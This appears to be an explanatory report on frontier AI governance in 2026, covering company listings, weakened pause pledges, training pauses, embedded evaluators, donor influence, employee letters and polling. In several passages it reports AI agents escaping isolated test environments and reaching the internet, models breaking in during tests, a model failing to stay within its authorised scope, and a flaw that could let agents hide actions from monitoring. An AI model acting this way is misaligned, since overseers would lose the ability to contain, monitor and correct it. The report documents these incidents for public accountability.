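Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from that offering and a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI was still private in October. That month, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible share sales. Google's and Meta's AI labs belong to companies that went public long ago. Founders hold most of the votes in both companies, and no separate trust elects either board.

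Anthropic's investors can't vote out cautious directors, though people often fear that impatient investors will do so after a listing. Ordinary shareholders together hold only 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and the private buyers received shares that don't carry that vote.

Pressure can come from bills instead. Of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion over a year, which is slightly less than those payments, so the company needs to keep growing. But the $117 billion alone would cover about twenty months of payments at the same rate, so Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months.

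A stock market listing can also make a company more accountable for its safety claims, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Delaware law also makes it easier for shareholders to sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and public purpose. They need 2 per cent of the shares if the company is private, but only $2 million worth if it is listed, which is about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the $88.91 closing price that Zinner reports.

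But an investor could use that right to complain that the directors had cared too much about humanity. Anthropic has prepared for this by warning investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. People who own no shares can't sue under this rule, however badly the company's conduct affects them.

### Promises with exceptions

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge. Anthropic now publishes plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models, but it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

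This follows from the case for staying in the race, but it makes the promise much weaker. Outsiders could check the old pledge without working out who was ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic judges its own lead, and the commitment no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to do more if a rival is more careful. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause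 may be dropped.

On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's share filing, like its new policy, makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back some work during 2026, and no law required them to.

| Company | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities | One kind of training for models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
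| Anthropic, summer | Claude models' break-ins during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra's failure in tests to stay reliably within its authorised scope | The model's planned public release in October | Open-ended when reported |

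OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both reasons for the company's summer pause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, and began releasing Astra on 3 September with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

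OpenAI ended its September pause in training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to a statement by the company quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the barriers around its research systems. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used.

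That was a serious test, and it found things a paper review would have missed. But outsiders have had to take OpenAI's word for some of the repairs. On 22 October, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

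The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product. Unlike the other decisions, this one came from the company's own tests, before any member of the public had used it.

### The outsiders now inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the importance of the employee-like access that both companies promised in September. Outsiders used to test models mainly in their finished form, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

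By 15 October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR is allowed to criticise in public.

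Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter.

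OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, for narrower work than it had promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce agreed to six weeks of work, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

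Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks only two of the four assessors are allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) also reports that Apollo's team must tell OpenAI if an employee without prior approval contacts them, before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

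The restriction on conversations is the most damaging, because employees often know which question an outsider has failed to ask. It came shortly after OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings may make other employees hesitate to speak either way.

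The right to publish was also in dispute. Amodei had written in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express quotes two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

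The final terms are better than that. Apollo, for example, can publish the limits on its work. If it learns something from an employee that it can't establish independently, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing.

### Do companies stop when danger is plain?

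One reading of this record is that companies stop when they can see a danger. OpenAI stopped training twice over one summer and autumn and shelved a product, and Anthropic halted some of its work. Both did more than a company that cared only about speed would have done.

The other reading, which fits most of the evidence better, is that the companies stop briefly, late and on their own terms. Three of the four decisions came after models had already escaped their limits, and both summer pauses came after models had broken into other organisations. The companies chose what to stop and when to start again. The September pause lasted 11 days, short even compared with a lead of a few months, so it showed little about whether OpenAI would accept losing its lead. The companies' written policies suggest they might not accept such a loss.

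The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the more charitable reading. But an unreliable agent is also a poor product and a legal risk, so caution and self-interest both favored shelving it. The two may conflict when a model works exactly as its buyer wants. None of the four decisions concerned wages or a government's ability to do without soldiers. A company has far less reason to hold back a reliable system that weakens other people's bargaining power, because its customers may want the system for that purpose.

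Courts may make it harder for companies to set their own terms. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from those practices. He counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

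If Bonta wins, breaking a safety promise will become more expensive. Companies might respond by promising less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard that applies even to companies that promise nothing.

AI companies are well placed to decide when to stop training, since they usually have the first evidence of danger and need nobody's permission to hold back their own models. But each day of waiting costs them money and may help a rival, so they are badly placed to decide alone when to restart. A law could let the company decide when to stop and require an independent body to check the repairs before training resumes.

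## Should wealthy patrons steer?

Wealthy donors have paid for much of the independent checking of AI companies, because inspectors paid by the companies have a reason to be lenient and governments have been slow to hire their own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse what its agents had done. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million the previous November from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

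Donors also start AI laboratories, pay people to advise legislators, and finance election campaigns. These activities constrain other people to very different degrees, so a good defence of one may not justify another.

### Laboratories, research and policy staff

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. According to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, the institute awarded $7 million to 37 projects that year. In December, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

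In 2017, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a further $30 million for OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He is also one of the largest donors to AI safety. His donations funded about $44 million of grants in 2023, many of them through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

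Spending on research has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists earlier successes, including Cybench, a set of tests that evaluators use to check models for hacking ability before release. The list is the funder's own account, and it shows that people used the work, which is easier to show than whether the work made AI safer.

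Donors have paid for policy advice too. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which collects data on AI and chips for policymakers. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. A legislator without technical staff gets an expert for free, but voters may not know who pays the expert's salary.

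Other patrons have different priorities. In October 2025, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network started a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget for 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually outspend them all. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that most of the foundation's wealth is on paper, in OpenAI shares. In October 2025, it committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, without a deadline. In March 2026, it promised $1 billion in grants within a year, after giving away only $7.6 million in 2024 (Almeida, 2026). Don Howard, who runs another Californian foundation,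 called an early round of $40.5 million "embarrassingly small". American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year. If the same rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would have to distribute about $6.5 billion a year.

### What election money bought in 2026

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants one federal framework instead of state laws, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI companies. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter rules. Both work through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains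 After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results shortly after the vote:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. The Bores race is more informative. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost in June although Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, and that she lost too,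 although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and Donalds then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician who ignored them to please a donor would have been taking a risk.

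This is some reassurance about elections in which voters are paying attention to AI, but donors have more influence where voters pay less attention, and that is where they spent. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Opponents of regulation also have an easier task than its supporters because they only have to block a bill, and a legislator who remembers what happened to Bores may not introduce one.

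Each side's spending also helps the other raise money. A week after Bores lost, Public First's advocacy arm said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). On the other side, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested.

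Anthropic (2026) has given that advocacy arm $40 million, on the condition that none of it is used to influence the election of any candidate. The condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because when one donor pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's gifts made up half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

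Musk, whose own company builds frontier AI, spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined total.

### Rob Reich's defence of foundations

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich asks why a democracy should permit large private foundations at all. A foundation that wastes its money can't lose customers as a company would, or votes as a government would, and the people it funds have good reason to flatter it. It can also last forever, following the instructions of a donor who died long ago. Taxpayers share the cost, since an American in the top tax bracket who gives away $100 million can save up to about $35 million in income tax.

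Reich agrees with the common defense that donors support causes the majority overlooks, but he thinks it is limited because a system in which the rich decide what to fund gives most weight to what the rich care about. He puts more trust in the argument that foundations can help society discover what works. Companies usually need a return within a few years, and politicians want results before the next election. Foundations need neither, so they can fund risky experiments that may take decades to succeed. Governments and markets can then adopt the successful ones.

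Andrew Carnegie's libraries show how patronage can leave the public in charge. Carnegie would pay for a building only if the town provided the land and promised to spend a sum equal to a tenth of his gift each year on running the library. Many towns accepted, but some voted against the tax this required and got no Carnegie library.

The first decade of AI safety research fits Reich's argument well. Companies had little reason to study dangers that no customer had noticed, and few voters had heard of them. Governments did fund related work on reliable software, but the first state body of its kind, Britain's AI Safety Institute, was set up in November 2023, more than eight years after the Future of Life Institute's grants. Redwood's work on AI control, which aims to keep safety measures effective even if a model tries to subvert them, has since spread to the British institute. Officials there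 could study the method and reject it if it was no good.

The argument applies less well to how donors fund AI safety now. Reich valued foundations for their patience, but Coefficient Giving now emphasises speed because it believes transformative AI may be only a few years away. Its typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. This is a reasonable way to fund research, where a bad grant mostly wastes money and time, but a worse way to fund people who write laws, since their mistakes affect everyone.

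Election spending fails Reich's test altogether. Legislators can judge the research a donor pays for, but a donor who pays for a campaign helps choose the legislators. Berger argues that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority behind them, such as farm animal welfare and global health. Donors can buy mosquito nets without a vote, but rules for AI companies need a majority, and a donor who spends heavily to produce one can't claim to be filling a gap that democracy left.

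Founding a laboratory was an experiment, but the public had no chance to reject it. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release, before any legislature had decided whether it wanted such a product.

### Donors who own shares

The people who know enough about AI to fund safety work early have often invested in AI early too. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that those pledges were worth $37.8 billion.

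Giving shares to charity removes the donor's private gain, but the charity still has more to spend if the company prospers. The OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict of interest. The conflict is less obvious in Redwood's investigation of OpenAI. Redwood's largest known backer gets most of its money from a couple who moved $500 million of shares in OpenAI's main rival into a charitable vehicle. There is no evidence that this affected Redwood's findings, but readers have to trust the funders as well as the researchers.

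Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees to list close relationships and financial interests that might affect a grant. Lawyers can then require an independent reviewer or remove the employee from the decision. Employees also can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy's public summary contains no rule about the donors' shares, which are worth far more than the employees' shares.

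Grant recipients can protect themselves by refusing money. Transformer reports that METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large laboratories. Several other safety groups had no published policy on gifts from laboratory employees. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

Donors can reply that they are funding restraint against their own financial interests. If Public First succeeded, for example, Anthropic would face stricter rules. But rules can cost a company less than its rivals, especially if it already follows most of them. A better test is whether donors fund campaigns that would sharply reduce the value of their shares, such as one to ban superintelligence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the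 funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder might turn down PauseAI for other reasons, such as doubts about its tactics, but outsiders can't easily tell which reason was decisive.

### One big funder or several?

A dominant funder can narrow the range of ideas in a field without holding any shares. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) says that Coefficient Giving gives much more to AI safety than any other funder, and at least ten times as much as almost all of them. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Researchers who do this may drop a good proposal before any funder sees it.

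Coefficient Giving admits to holding a "concentrated share" of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It says it was slow to recognise that more capable models had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad another fund had been paying for some of that work. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, with over $200 million coming from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The outside money makes it less dependent on one couple, but the same staff still recommend the grants.

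Lewars would therefore rather have two funders of Coefficient Giving's size than one twice as big. (He advises wealthy donors for a living, and says readers should discount his argument accordingly.) He concedes that more funders also mean more chances for one of them to back something harmful, the unilateralist's curse again. In an invented example, each funder independently has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting a good project and a 5 per cent chance of approving a harmful one:

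| Funders | Approvals needed | Good project gets nothing | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | 2 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 1 | Almost never | 54% |

Three funders acting separately would be a clear improvement for most research, where a bad project does little damage. For a project that could do serious harm, such as publishing a method that also makes models more capable, it would be better if two of them had to agree. Both benefits shrink if the funders hire from the same small community, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

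### Patrons who helped to start the race

Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would dominate AI. Several OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, later left to found Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its first investors. Musk started xAI in 2023. So three of the companies now racing each other began with money from people who were worried about AI.

The patrons and the researchers were also personally close. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and shared a house with Amodei and another OpenAI researcher. Both men advised Open Philanthropy, which disclosed all of these ties. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite that dropped the policy's promise to pause. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, but people who live and work together are unlikely to be the first to notice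 a mistake they all share.

The patrons can fairly reply that Google already had the money and researchers to build advanced AI, and that it published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was also small compared with the $1 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and it bought a board seat from which to argue for safety. But Microsoft could invest in OpenAI only because donors had already created it, and nobody knows how much later the race would have started without them. Their record is still a reason for caution about Reich's argument from discovery, which works best when someone can end an experiment that goes wrong.

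### Making patronage more acceptable

Disclosure is the easiest reform. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' independent election spending, so Congress can't simply cap it. In the same case, the Court upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one. HR NEWS reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Congress could probably require groups like this, on both sides, to name their large donors. Foundations could publish their donors' holdings in AI companies beside each grant that affects those companies.

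Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A donor could go further by giving shares to a trustee with instructions to sell them, and letting independent experts choose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already partly separates funding grants from choosing them. Several recommenders each say how much they would value additional money for each applicant, and a program combines their answers into a suggested allocation. The fund designed this process to favour projects that one recommender is excited about over those that everybody finds acceptable. That protects unusual ideas, though donors still choose the system and make the final decision.

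Time limits would prevent a foundation from becoming more powerful every year. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, his supporters offered a bill that would have capped its assets at $100 million, limited its lifespan, and let a group of senior officials and university presidents block its choice of trustees. The Senate never passed the bill, and in 1913 New York State gave him a charter without those limits. Such limits would matter more for a foundation that owns part of an AI company. If the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake grew by 20 per cent a year and the foundation gave away 5 per cent of it annually, it would still have about $480 billion after ten years. A deadline for spending the money would stop that growth but also give the foundation more influence in the meantime.

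Donors could also copy Carnegie's bargain by offering to pay half the cost of a public AI inspectorate for three years, rather than choosing and paying AI evaluators indefinitely. In return, a legislature would have to pay the other half, appoint the inspectorate's head and agree to cover the full cost afterwards. The legislature could refuse, but if it accepted, the inspectors would answer to elected representatives, and the donors would have no say over whom they investigated.

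Patrons can fund public debate about AI on similar terms. An independent body would choose the participants, the questions and the expert witnesses, and publish the conclusions whatever they were. The donor would pay the full sum before the first meeting, so they couldn't withdraw it if the participants called for higher taxes on AI fortunes.

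## What part should researchers and the public have?

Researchers at AI companies often learn about a danger before directors, regulators or donors do, and they have leverage because the companies still need their work. Most citizens have neither early knowledge nor leverage, but they will live with the results, and nobody can claim a mandate to decide for them without their consent.

### The Franck Report and Asilomar

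In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago tried to influence how the United States would use the atomic bomb. Their committee, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote that America couldn't keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries less likely to trust an American plan for international control. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead.

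Franck took the report to Washington, but a committee advising the Secretary of War had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four physicists advising the committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet test of 1949 showed that Franck's group was right about the arms race.

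Biologists had more success thirty years later. They had learned to combine DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, and some feared the work might create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The rules remained in force, though the institutes relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

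The Chicago scientists had already done most of the work the bomb required, so they had little left to withhold. They could only advise a wartime government in secret. The biologists were doing the risky experiments themselves and could stop without anyone's permission. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet, and the biologists gave up little by pausing for several months.

| | Franck Report | Asilomar | Frontier AI in 2026 |
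|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the work | The US government | Mostly public research agencies | Companies and their investors |
| Who would have to agree | One government | A small field of researchers | A few companies in at least two countries |
| Commercial interest | None | Little before 1976 | Very large |
| What researchers can withhold | Very little by June 1945 | The experiments themselves | Their labour, while companies need it |

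Frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 in that only a few laboratories do the most dangerous work. The main difference is that a biologist who broke the rules could lose a grant, while an AI company that moves faster usually pleases its investors. AI researchers also have no professional licence to lose. Rules that researchers write for themselves are therefore unlikely to hold unless a government enforces them or employees use their bargaining power.

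### Two appeals from scientists

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

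The companies continued their work after the statement. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed. The statement may have made such a bill easier to propose, but nobody can show that it did.

At launch, 1,134 AI industry employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). According to a saved copy of the list, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

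Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an early count of the letter's signatories. They made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. These shares understate support among researchers, because the employee totals presumably include people in sales and administration. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter.

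Franck's group had written against the government's plans, but these employees had their employers' support. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This support made it harder to dismiss the signatories as a few unhappy staff, but it also made the letter weak evidence of what they would demand if their employers disagreed.

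Nate Soares thought the letter's wording was much too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz also would have preferred stronger language, but thinks the ambiguity allowed people with very different views of the danger to sign. Soares is right that the letter leaves out how large experts think the risk is, but a blunter letter would probably have lost the signatures of some of the people best placed to act on it.

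The letter had more effect on companies than on the government it addressed. Within two months, Amodei had called for pacing and both companies had promised to admit outside evaluators, though the Hugging Face attack also contributed. In November, OpenAI published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text during training. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using such figures to measure pace, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. That could become one of the tools the signatories wanted. However, the White House adviser David Sacks told the laboratories that they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). The signatories had asked for government help because they believed competition prevented the laboratories from doing so.

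### Leaving, refusing and reporting

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Eunews, he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He worried about competitive pressure, which can push teams to skip oversight steps. Other researchers left for different reasons, such as Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in February over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

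Resigning makes an employee's warning more credible, because they give up a salary and sometimes company shares. But they also leave the place where problems first appear, and the company can replace them with someone less worried.

Employees can instead stay and refuse particular work. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

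Refusal by researchers will have less effect as AI takes over their work. Rodriguez (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. A company whose agents could do all the research might let its staff leave. Researchers therefore have good reason to use their leverage soon to win protections that don't depend on it, such as an independent inspectorate.

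Employees who report a danger to the authorities sacrifice less than those who resign, if the law protects them. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns to anyone but the companies. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to a responsible manager. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

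California's law has gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may have to rely on more general laws. It also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people staff may report to. This matters because two of the safety workers OpenAI fired believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators. Finally, the law protects reports of a specific danger or violation, but Coxon complained about the race, which is legal. An investigator would have no breach to look into, so such a complaint needs a political answer.

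### Does understanding AI give researchers a right to decide?

Oppenheimer and his colleagues admitted in June 1945 that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. AI researchers face the same objection, and many also own shares in the companies they would be judging.

In "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. The political theorist Hélène Landemore objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the statement includes society only as a beneficiary, with no part in the decisions.

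This objection limits what researchers may decide, but it is not a reason to ignore their evidence. Officials in 1945 could have accepted Franck's forecast of an arms race and still rejected his advice. "Pacing the Frontier" mostly respects this limit, since it asks for a way to slow AI and leaves open whether to use it. The limit is harder to respect when scientists choose the questions. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the meeting produced careful rules about laboratory accidents but none about those subjects.

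### What polls can and can't settle

The October 2025 statement made public buy-in a condition for building superintelligence, but included no way to measure it. Polls are the obvious method. The Pew Research Center, Gallup (with the Special Competitive Studies Project) and the Future of Life Institute each ran a large American poll in 2025, and all three found more caution than enthusiasm.

| Poll | Adults asked | Question | Answers |
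|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
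| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

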